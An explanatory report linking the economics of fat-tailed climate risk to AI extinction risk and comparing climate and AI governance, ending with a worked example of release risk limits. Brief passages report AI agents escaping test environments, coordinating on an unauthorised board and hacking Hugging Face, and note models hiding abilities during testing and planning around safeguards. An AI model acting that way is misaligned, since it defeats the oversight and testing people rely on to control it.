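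Stern still assumed that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by at most 4.5°C, while some published studies did not rule out 10°C or more. When researchers reran the model with those higher values included, the estimated cost more than tripled in some versions, and the discount rate mattered much less. Economists who had treated climate policy as an investment with a fairly sure return began to treat it as insurance. People insure their houses although most houses never burn down. Quiggin (2018) notes in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its chance is below 5%, and that most of the risks people insure against would meet that definition.

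### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Weitzman (2009) gave a mathematical reason for concentrating on extreme outcomes. Nobody has observed warming as fast and as large as the worst projections, so scientists don't know how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more probable. If outcomes follow a bell curve whose spread is known, the chance of a result at least five standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If there is a 10% chance that the true spread is twice as large, the chance of such a result rises to about 1 in 1,600.

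A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls exponentially or faster, as it does in a normal distribution (the bell curve). It has a fat tail if the probability falls more slowly, for example as an inverse power of the outcome's size. Weitzman showed that not knowing a distribution's spread can turn a thin tail into a fat one.

To see what this does to policy, set today's consumption at 1 and write future consumption as e<sup>y</sup>, so that a very negative y means ruin. With the standard utility function, an extra unit of consumption in the future is worth e<sup>−γy</sup>, where γ is the risk aversion coefficient. The amount people should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is then

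β × ∫ e<sup>−γy</sup> f(y) dy

Here f(y) is the probability density of y, and β is the weight people give to future wellbeing. If y is normally distributed with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the answer is finite and equals β × e<sup>−γμ + γ²s²/2</sup>.

But suppose people have to infer s from n past observations and a prior belief about s whose strength Weitzman calls k. The normal distribution then becomes a Student-t distribution, and for very bad outcomes f(y) shrinks only in proportion to 1/|y|<sup>n+k</sup>, while e<sup>−γy</sup> grows exponentially. With γ at 2 and n + k at 10, moving from y = −10 to y = −20 makes the outcome about 1,000 times less probable but makes an extra unit of consumption about 485 million times more valuable. As y falls further, the value keeps growing faster than the probability shrinks, so the integral is infinite. With more observations,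 this starts at a lower y, but the integral remains infinite for any finite number of them.

Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". He didn't conclude that people should spend everything they have on the climate. To get a finite answer, he set a floor under consumption at the level where people die, and he derived the floor from the value of a statistical life. The theorem then holds in a weaker form: the amount people should give up rises without limit as the value they place on avoiding the catastrophe rises. If that value is λ years of consumption and γ is 2, the most they should pay to remove a probability q of a life-ending catastrophe is

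qλ/(1 + qλ)

Weitzman thought λ was about 100 for one person's death and perhaps 1,000 or more for the end of civilisation. Removing a 0.5% chance of catastrophe is worth 83% of consumption if λ is 1,000 and 33% if it is 100. Because λ is in years of consumption, these percentages are best read as shares of a single year's consumption. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

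### Two tails with the same median

*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares two distributions for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. Above the median, one is normal and the other is Pareto, the standard example of a fat-tailed distribution. The last two columns below give the share of the expected loss that comes from warming at or above each level, counting only outcomes above the median. They add an invented measure of damage, which grows with the cube of the warming and reaches a total loss of output at 12°C.

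| Warming of at least | Chance, thin tail | Chance, fat tail | Share of loss, thin tail | Share of loss, fat tail |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% | 55% | 77% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% | 13% | 60% |
| 8°C | 0.03% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 44% |
| 10°C | 0.00007% | 1.4% | 0.002% | 31% |

(Weitzman's table has 0.3% for the thin tail at 8°C, which appears to be a misprint.)

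Warming above 8°C accounts for nearly half of the expected loss under the fat-tailed distribution but almost none under the thin-tailed one. Quiggin similarly attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to extremely unlikely outcomes.

The insurance argument depends on severe damage at high temperatures as well as a fat tail in temperature. Under the damage formula that economists commonly used, 10°C of warming would destroy only 19% of output. Weitzman calculates that such a loss two centuries from now would be equivalent to the economy growing by 1.9% a year until then instead of 2%. With that formula, the fat tail makes the expected loss only about a quarter higher than the median, compared with about 70% higher under the steeper formula in the table. Nobody has data on damage at such temperatures, so the choice between the formulas is largely a guess.

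The insurance argument also requires that the spending reduce the risk. In Weitzman's fat-tailed case, holding greenhouse gases at 500 parts per million instead of 800 cuts the chance of at least 10°C of warming from 4.8% to 0.8%. The cost of cutting emissions is the premium paid for that reduction.

### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that economists should choose their probability distributions carefully but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One condition is that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus's 2010 paper gives the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> or far smaller. They should do the same for every other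 remote hazard that might end civilisation, and they would soon run out of money. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

The tail must also be fat enough. Suppose the chance of consumption falling below a small fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c<sup>k</sup>, where k now measures how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse. The expected loss is infinite only if γ is at least k + 1. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, many of them due to wars or swings in commodity prices. He found that k was about 4.2 for disasters in general and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. γ would have to be at least 5.2 or 3.4, respectively, for the expected loss to be infinite, well above the 2 that Weitzman uses. Nordhaus also argued from ice-core records that a doubling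 of carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming, which would end the tail at that point.

Finally, a fat tail may have no bearing on what to do. If nobody can deflect the largest asteroids, the damage they would cause is no reason to spend more on asteroid defence.

The asteroid example is a convincing reason not to take the infinity literally. The historical estimates are less convincing, because they come from countries that collapsed while the rest of the world carried on. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, objects that Nordhaus assumes future climate catastrophes will resemble past economic ones, which is the kind of extrapolation Weitzman distrusts.

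### Weitzman's reply

In Weitzman (2009), *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, and the 2011 article, Weitzman conceded that any sensible model needs a limit on losses. He called the infinity a "side show" and worried more that the answer then depends on where economists put the limit. In his own rough calculation, an American's statistical life is worth about 200 years of income, so if 10°C of warming meant the death of humanity and had a 5% chance of happening, each person should pay about ten years of income to avoid it. He then listed reasons why this figure could be much too high or much too low.

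Dietz tested a finite version in a 2011 study, capping losses at 99% of consumption. According to Frank, the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was between $224 and $378 in a world that stabilises its greenhouse gases, whereas the US government had got about $43 from the same model. Some of that gap comes from the government's higher discount rate. Still, the study suggests that extreme outcomes can matter a great deal even when losses are finite.

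Weitzman answered the complaint about remote hazards by saying that each may deserve its own estimate. Besides climate change, he listed pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway rogue computers", among others. He thought climate change the most worrying, partly because astronomers know enough about asteroids to put the chance of a very large impact within two centuries at about one ten-thousandth of the chance of a climate cataclysm. Good evidence can make a tail thinner, and it has since done so to some extent for climate. Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, notes that by 2021 the IPCC's "very likely" range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide ended at 5.0°C, although the panel was less confident of that upper limit than of the lower one.

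Weitzman also asked how a policymaker should act if they think the thin-tailed and fat-tailed models are equally likely to be right. Averaging the two models in the table gives a 0.7% chance of at least 10°C. That is half the fat-tailed figure but 10,000 times the thin-tailed one, so the policymaker should act much more as if the tail were fat than as if it were thin.

### Which possibilities to count

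Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed less about climate science or economic theory than about which possibilities belong in the calculation. Both thought a collapse of civilisation was very unlikely but admitted they didn't know how unlikely. Nordhaus took this uncertainty as a reason to leave collapse out of the model and let committees with wider expertise consider it separately, while Weitzman took it as a reason to include it. More data might make a particular scenario measurable, but data can't determine how economists should treat the scenarios that remain unmeasurable.

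If that is right, practical and ethical reasons can help settle the matter, and Frank offers an ethical one. Scientists who advise governments have a duty to be honest about uncertainty and to consider the consequences of being wrong in each direction. When the evidence permits both a thin and a fat tail, an adviser should therefore ask which mistake would be worse. An economist who exaggerates the climate danger may cause a government to set its carbon tax too high, a mistake that people can notice and correct, while one who understates it may contribute to a catastrophe.

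Frank admits that the argument is weaker if the evidence somewhat favours the thin tail, because advisers would then have to trade accuracy against safety. The argument also depends on too much caution being less harmful than too little. A government that spent without limit on improbable dangers would cause what Frank calls a "mitigation catastrophe". He thinks that, for climate, setting a reasonable ceiling on the value of civilisation avoids this.

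Dethier adds that economists who count speculative climate disasters should also count equally speculative ones from other sources, including AI. Otherwise, they will make climate policy look better than it is.

### What carries over to AI

The argument for insuring against extinction from AI doesn't depend on the dismal theorem. For people alive today, extinction would be a very large but bounded loss, and the published probabilities are not vanishingly small. Jones valued a remaining life at 180 years of consumption. With that value and γ = 2 in Weitzman's formula, removing a 5% chance of extinction is worth 90% of a year's consumption, and removing the superforecasters' 0.38% chance is worth 41%. Removing a one-in-a-million chance is worth only about 0.02%, so this version doesn't justify the unlimited spending on remote hazards that Nordhaus objected to.

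The mechanism behind the theorem also works differently when there are only two outcomes. In the climate model, not knowing the spread makes ruin more probable. But if humanity either survives or dies out, the expected loss depends only on the average probability of extinction, and being unsure of that probability doesn't add to it. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 9% should pay as much as someone who is certain that it is 5%. (People who dislike unknown odds might pay more. Dietz cites an estimate that this dislike could account for more than half of what society would pay to cut emissions.)

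The warning against relying on best guesses does apply to AI. Suppose an official thinks the risk of extinction is probably 0.1% but sees one chance in ten that it is really 20%. The average is 2.1%, so using the best guess of 0.1% would understate the expected loss by a factor of about 20.

The comparison with climate is closer for AI disasters short of extinction, because they could vary widely in size. Suppose disasters that kill ten times as many people are one-tenth as likely. Those that kill between 1 million and 10 million people would then cause as many expected deaths as those that kill between 1,000 and 10,000. A regulator who looked only at the small incidents on record would miss most of the expected harm.

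Insurance is an imperfect model for any of these precautions. Fire insurance compensates a homeowner after a fire, but nobody would be alive to receive compensation after extinction. Safety research and pauses are more like smoke alarms and fireproof doors, which cost money and may not save the house. For climate policy, Weitzman wanted to know how much it would cost to reduce the tail risk and how far the risk would fall. He could at least estimate how the chance of extreme warming falls as emissions do. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much a year's pause would change the risk from AI.

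A larger difficulty is that the benefits of AI may have a fat tail too. In *Climate Shock*, Wagner and Weitzman compare global warming to an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting the Earth. If it were due in ten years, they write, people would do everything they could to deflect it. If it were due in a century, people might argue for a few more years about how to respond but would still act soon. The AI researchers' median estimate is also 5%, but AI could cure diseases if the catastrophe didn't happen, while an asteroid that missed would bring no benefit.

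Suppose, for illustration, that an advanced AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, a 5% chance of giving everyone the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's models, and a 90% chance of changing nothing. People who would otherwise live for 40 more years lose two expected years from the risk of death and gain 68 from the chance of a longer life. As in the climate case, the unlikely extremes determine the result, but here they favour going ahead. Extra wealth alone wouldn't have this effect if γ is above 1, because utility in Jones's models then has a ceiling. Valuing future generations would increase the expected loss and could reverse the result. If both tails were fat enough to make the expected gains and losses infinite, the overall expected value would be undefined and couldn't guide the decision.

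Taking extreme outcomes seriously therefore supports caution only when the bad extreme outweighs the good one, or when people can reduce the risk of the bad one without giving up the good. A permanent ban gives up the good extreme, while a pause may only postpone it. Frank's ethical argument leads to the same distinction. Six months of unnecessary testing might be a mild and correctable mistake, like a carbon tax set too high, but permanently giving up a technology that would have ended most disease would not be.

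## Where AI risk resembles climate risk and where it does not

Shortly before world leaders met at the UN in September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats", according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). People who compare AI with climate change often want to apply a climate remedy to AI, such as a carbon tax, an emissions treaty or a scientific panel. Each of these suits particular features of the climate problem, so whether it would work for AI depends on whether AI shares those features.

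### Features in common

An AI that escaped its developer's control could harm people who had never used it, just as carbon dioxide from one country's power stations raises the sea on another's coast. Economists usually propose charging whoever causes such harm. Guterres demanded in his last address to the General Assembly that "polluters must pay" (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). For AI, the equivalents are legal liability and the taxes that Jones, Acemoglu and Lensman discuss. Liability is suited to damage that a company could afford to compensate, such as a hospital's losses from a cyberattack. It can't deter extinction in the same way, because nobody would be left to sue, so governments would need rules that apply beforehand. Liability also depends on identifying who is responsible. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility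 for AI*, complains that the UN's new scientific panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it, and fears that policies based on the panel's work will leave them out too.

Restraint in emitting carbon or developing AI benefits everyone, so each party is tempted to leave it to the others. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45°C. A country with 1% of the world's emissions that cut them to zero for a year would prevent about 0.0002°C of warming, and most of the benefit would go to people in other countries. The temptation should be weaker for AI if the danger is as large as many researchers think. By the earlier break-even calculation, a $290 billion precaution is worth its cost, counting only American lives, if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 12,000. A large country could thus gain from acting alone, provided its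 restraint lowers the risk. A developer that stops may achieve nothing if a rival soon builds the same system, whereas one country's emissions cuts nearly always help a little.

Both climate change and AI can have irreversible effects. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit today will still be warming the planet in a thousand years, and a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies. But a government that has emitted too much can still emit less later or, at high cost, remove carbon dioxide from the air, so climate policy can target total emissions over many years. With AI, a single release could be irreversible, so any review has to happen before the release.

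With both risks, people may also cross a dangerous threshold without noticing. By some estimates, Greenland's ice sheet will begin an unstoppable decline at about 1.5°C of warming, but take thousands of years to melt. AI developers learn what a model can do only by testing it, and a model may conceal an ability if it detects that it is being tested. A safety margin is the natural precaution in both cases. Climate negotiators can state theirs in degrees, but AI has no agreed scale of danger, so developers would have to test after each small increase in capability and allow for the possibility that the tests missed something.

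Those who profit from a hazard have reason to dispute the evidence for it. From the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists projected global warming accurately while the company publicly emphasised doubts. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest, but several of their leaders, including Amodei, have warned of catastrophe. However, an executive can admit that AI is dangerous in general and still play down a failure at their own company. Evidence of AI risk is also harder for outsiders to check. Any well-equipped laboratory can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, while much of the evidence about AI systems is held by the companies that build them. Independent access to models and compulsory incident reports therefore matter more for AI than their equivalents do for climate.

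### Cowen's demand for a model

Scientists at Mauna Loa in Hawaii began measuring carbon dioxide in 1958, when the air contained about 315 parts per million. It now contains more than 425. Most climate models published since the 1970s predicted later warming well.

The economist Tyler Cowen asked for models of AI risk comparable to those for climate change. In a 2023 podcast interview, quoted in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, he recalled asking well-informed people whether there was "any actual mathematical model of this process" by which AI would end the world. People who worry about Covid-19 or the climate can point to many models, which critics can inspect and test against data. Cowen had found none for AI after some 20 years of serious discussion, and he invited people worried about AI to join "the discourse of science".

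A column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) likewise objected that the pessimists lacked the peer-reviewed support that climate scientists have, and were asking the world to stop a major technology on very little confirmed research. It added that market prices showed no sign of approaching doom. The point about prices is weak, because an investor who correctly bet on extinction could never spend the winnings. (Widespread fear of it might still raise interest rates, since people would have less reason to save.)

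Some readers replied that Cowen was wrong to ask for a model tested against data. One argued that nobody could have built such a model ten million years ago to show the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to those of ground sloths. Another doubted that Cowen would insist on equations before consulting defence experts about a war with China, and noted that climate researchers also rely on expert judgement about how governments would respond to waves of refugees. Someone else built a simple simulation in which AI systems become better aligned until their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. By that person's account, Cowen thought the simulation was cool but not evidence.

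Cowen also described AI catastrophe as one distant possibility among many and concluded that "we should take the plunge". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that not knowing how a technology will turn out is no reason to think it safe. He put the existential risk at 33%, so he also expected that things would probably be fine.

Cowen was right that a formal model exposes its assumptions to criticism. Such models have since come from Jones and from Growiec and Prettner, but these either take the probability of catastrophe as an input or leave it open, and nobody can test them against past catastrophes.

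In the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, nuclear engineers estimated the probability of accidents that had never happened by breaking a catastrophic failure down into smaller ones, estimating the chance of each and combining the results. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that this method is hard to apply to AI because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas a general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. The EU's code of practice asks developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on what those methods are.

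Climate researchers can predict temperatures from emissions far better than they can predict what 10°C of warming would do to society, so Weitzman's choice of damage formula was largely a guess. For AI, people have to guess both how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. A regulator can therefore calculate a carbon tax, with a wide margin of error, but has no comparable way to calculate a tax on a model's contribution to extinction risk. This favours rules that generate data, such as incident reporting, over rules that work only with a good estimate.

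### Months instead of decades

The planet is warming by 0.2°C to 0.3°C per decade. The UN's scientific panel says the complexity of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months (Reuters, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, 2026). Climate negotiators can set a target for 2050 and revisit it every five years, but an AI rule tied to fixed dates could be obsolete before it takes effect. It makes more sense to tie AI obligations to what a system can do.

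The difference in timing also changes how much the discount rate matters. Stern discounted future consumption at about 1.4% a year and Nordhaus at about 5.5%. The table shows what $1 trillion of damage is worth today at each rate.

| Years until the damage | Value today at 1.4% | Value today at 5.5% | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | $933 billion | $765 billion | 1.2 |
| 10 | $870 billion | $585 billion | 1.5 |
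| 50 | $499 billion | $69 billion | 7 |
| 100 | $249 billion | $4.7 billion | 53 |

Much of the damage from today's emissions will come in later generations, so two economists who agree about the science but use different discount rates can disagree fiftyfold about how much to spend on preventing it. For years, this was the main argument in climate economics. Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI covers the next decade, and over ten years the same two rates give answers that differ by only half. The dispute over the probability is far larger. Discounting still matters to anyone who counts the centuries that would be lost after an extinction, as it did in Jones's models.

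Climate policy requires people to make sacrifices largely for their descendants. If an AI catastrophe could happen within ten years, caution would protect most of the people who make sacrifices for it, and politicians could appeal to voters' self-interest. However, those voters would also be giving up or postponing whatever AI could do for them.

### Looking for a clean substitute

In *An audacious singularity analogy*, the futurist David Wood (2025) argues that people who hear only "pause" or "sacrifice" will resist, especially if they expect AI to cure ageing. Clean energy escaped this problem when it became cheaper than fossil fuels, because users could then get the same electricity for less money. Wood thinks AI developers would switch just as willingly to designs without autonomy or wills of their own, such as Bengio's "Scientist AI" or the "Tool AI" that Anthony Aguirre of the Future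 of Life Institute favours, if those designs could deliver the same benefits.

Wood admits that this is too simple, since powerful interests would resist the change and it is hard to separate safe AI from dangerous AI. Customers pay for AI agents because the agents can act without supervision, so a system without autonomy would not give them the same service. Nobody has yet shown that a safer design can match the most capable models in every area.

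Solar power became cheap after governments had subsidised it for decades while it was a poor bargain for most buyers. Governments could support safer AI designs in the same way without first agreeing on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. They could start with medicine, where people hope AI will do much of its good. But the subsidies would reduce the danger only if developers then stopped building the riskier systems, and cheap solar power has not ended the use of coal.

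### A few builders and a possible opponent

Inspectors could monitor the supply chain for advanced AI far more easily than the fossil fuel use of billions of people. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and nearly all of them depend on advanced chips that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes with machines sold only by ASML, a Dutch company. This advantage may not last, because better algorithms and cheaper chips let more companies reach any given level of capability. Because there are so few developers, one company that refuses to cooperate also matters much more than one driver who keeps using petrol.

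Each tonne of carbon dioxide does a little harm, so a government can put a price on it and let people decide which tonnes are worth emitting. Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit works better than a price when the harm from each additional unit of an activity rises steeply and the regulator is unsure what the restriction will cost. An AI catastrophe might be a single event in which the last increase in capability does nearly all the damage, which is an argument for limits. This argument applies less to what Growiec and Prettner, borrowing a term from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, call accumulative existential risk, in which people gradually lose influence over their future. Gradual measures like those of climate policy could suit that risk.

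Unlike a sea wall, an AI safeguard might become less effective once its design is known. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026 had broken out of their testing environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It describes three conditions for losing control of an AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The brief concludes that all three were present in a real system, and that it is an open question whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand them and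 plan around them.

The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and it thought the most immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. But if AI systems can work around countermeasures, a long period without accidents is less reassuring than it would be for a dam. Regulators would need people to keep trying to defeat each safeguard as the systems improve. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation and medicine, but warned that these may not be enough for more capable agents.

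### Scientific panels

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, modeled partly on the IPCC and the panel that studies ozone depletion, to build scientific consensus. AI now has two bodies with a similar purpose. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, and the other is a UN panel that the General Assembly created in August 2025.

| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel on AI |
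|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate science, effects and responses | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |
| Experts | Scientists from around the world | More than 100 advise the writers | 40 members |
| Role of governments | Help set questions, review drafts, approve summaries | Nominate some of the advisers | Appoint the members, but don't approve findings |
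| Time between reports | Six to seven years | One year | One year, with briefs in between |

The IPCC's procedure is slow because governments are closely involved, but governments that have approved a summary also find it awkward to dispute the science later. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) counts six full assessments in 37 years, each closely tied to international climate policy. At the rate of progress the UN panel reports, however, the tasks AI can do would become three to eight times as complex in one year and more than 1,000 times as complex over a six-year cycle.

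The UN panel can move faster, and it published its brief about two months after the Hugging Face attack. The drawbacks of that speed, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, are that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports and that the panel has to invent its own procedures. Developing countries wanted more government involvement, while richer ones strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology companies, which makes the panel's independence from industry harder to guarantee. The two AI bodies are also less independent of each other than they look, since Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the panel.

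*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis's view that shared scientific understanding was a "precondition for progress" on climate change. For AI, they recommend several complementary reports, which should cover benefits as well as risks so that more countries take part. Shared understanding may still not be enough, and the UN panel warned in July that clear evidence about AI may come too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

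### Emissions targets and limits on computing power

AI policy's closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10<sup>26</sup>. Both laws use the amount to decide which developers have extra duties, but neither caps it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty that would go further, requiring audits above a compute threshold and letting an international network of safety institutes pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

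One big advantage of regulating computation is that regulators can estimate it before training begins, whereas they can test a model's capabilities only afterwards. But its relation to harm is unstable. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whoever emits it, while a given amount of computation produces more capable models every year as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every eight months, after two years a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations allows a model that would originally have needed 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Some treaty proposals would lower the cap over time for this reason. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computation while it works on a problem, which a limit on training doesn't restrict.

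Climate negotiators can use a temperature goal to calculate how much more carbon dioxide the world may emit. Nobody knows how to derive a limit on computation from an acceptable chance of catastrophe in the same way, so a cap on AI training would, like a speed limit, be a rough precaution.

### The record of climate agreements

Scientific consensus has not produced enough restraint on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries only. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and China, whose emissions were about to rise sharply, had no target. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each chose its own target and none faces a penalty for missing it. The United States has left that agreement twice. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. The agreements did some good, since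 the UN's projections of warming by 2100 have fallen since 2015, but much of that fall is due to cheaper clean energy.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, did far better. Governments signed it before scientists had fully confirmed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were causing the hole over Antarctica. They first agreed only to halve production, then tightened the limits as evidence grew and substitutes became available. Members could not trade the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Every country eventually joined, and production of the banned substances has fallen by about 99%.

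Like CFCs, advanced AI has few producers, and a ban on selling chips to countries outside an agreement could work like the Montreal Protocol's trade rule. But CFCs were easier to give up, because companies soon found other ways to cool refrigerators and nobody expected CFCs to bring the medical or military advances that some people expect from AI. Cheating on an AI agreement may also be easier to hide. When factories in eastern China secretly resumed making one of the banned chemicals after 2012, scientists found the emissions in air samples from Korea and Japan. A secret training run leaves no such trace, though large data centres are hard to conceal and use a lot of electricity.

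This suggests that an AI agreement is more likely to succeed if it starts with modest limits that governments can tighten, includes the countries with the leading developers, and puts countries that stay out at a disadvantage. A permanent ban on advanced AI, with no substitute available, would require more than any climate agreement has achieved. A temporary pause would require less, but a country that suspected cheating would have only months to respond, whereas climate negotiators have had years.

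### The UN appeals of September 2026

The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. On 21 September, the day of the scientific panel's brief, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China.

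The next day Guterres urged leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and to work towards a multilateral framework for managing its risks. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue asked the Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

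These appeals contain no equivalent of an emissions target. They would make AI more transparent and better tested, which is useful if people disagree about the danger, but they would not by themselves slow development. The absence of the United States and China weakens these appeals even more than it weakened Kyoto, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. The two countries did reach a deal that month on handling AI incidents. It covers much less than the leaders' appeal, but it includes the countries whose companies build the systems.

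Aguirre welcomed the appeals but thought them insufficient. He wants every country to license AI developers, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. The market ban resembles the trade rule that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed, and the 20 countries could adopt it without waiting for the United States or China. Germany and Canada are valuable customers, but they would lose access to the best models until the companies complied, a much larger sacrifice than doing without imported CFCs.

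## Turning caution into risk limits and release decisions

The leaders who appealed to the UN in September 2026 want developers to test AI systems before releasing them. Tests can determine whether a system is released only if someone has already set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Regulators of nuclear power and aircraft have set such limits for decades, and AI developers have borrowed parts of their method.

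### One model from hazard to release

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Security firms want to use it to find flaws before attackers do. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The developer's risk managers start by defining a hazard precisely enough to analyse. They choose an attack in which criminals use the model to disable a region's hospitals, because "cyberattacks" is too broad a category. They estimate that it would kill about 1,000 people.

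They estimate how likely the event is by breaking it into stages. They expect criminals to make 200 serious attempts a year to misuse the model. Filters that detect and refuse harmful requests would stop 90% of these, leaving 20. Each of the 20 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling the hospitals, counting only attacks that would have failed without the model. The yearly chance of a disaster is therefore about 1 in 50. The company's board tolerates 1 in 1,000, so the risk is 20 times the board's limit.

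The managers then look for more safeguards. Checking customers' identities would cut the attempts to 40, and a better filter would stop 97.5% of those, which would bring the risk down to exactly 1 in 1,000. But this calculation assumes the filter works as well on the remaining attackers as on the original ones. Criminals who can get past an identity check are probably more skilled than average, and so better at evading the filter.

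| Release plan | Serious attempts a year | Share that evade the filter | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anyone, with the current filter | 200 | 10% | 1 in 50 |
| Identity checks and a better filter | 40 | 2.5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, against more skilled attackers | 40 | 10% | 1 in 250 |
| Vetted security firms only, against more skilled attackers | 10 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

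The managers release the model only to vetted security firms, because that plan meets the limit even on the pessimistic assumption about the filter.

After the release, they count attempts at misuse and pay testers to try to evade the filter. They would learn almost nothing from a year without a disaster, since that is the usual outcome even when the risk is 1 in 50. They agree in advance to withdraw the model if attempts exceed 10 a year or the testers succeed more than 10% of the time. They also redo the analysis whenever the model gets new tools.

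### Where tolerated levels come from

The board in the example simply picked its limit of 1 in 1,000, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the dangers people already faced. It decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. That risk was then about 1 in 2,000 a year for the average American, so the goal for a reactor was about 1 in 2 million a year.

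Nobody can observe so small a risk directly, so the Commission also uses a working target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of severe damage to a reactor's core. At that limit, America's 90-odd reactors would have about one damaged core per century. The worldwide rate has been higher, at about 1 in 4,000, because at least five power reactors have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Nuclear regulators can at least compare their estimates with this record and correct those that were too optimistic.

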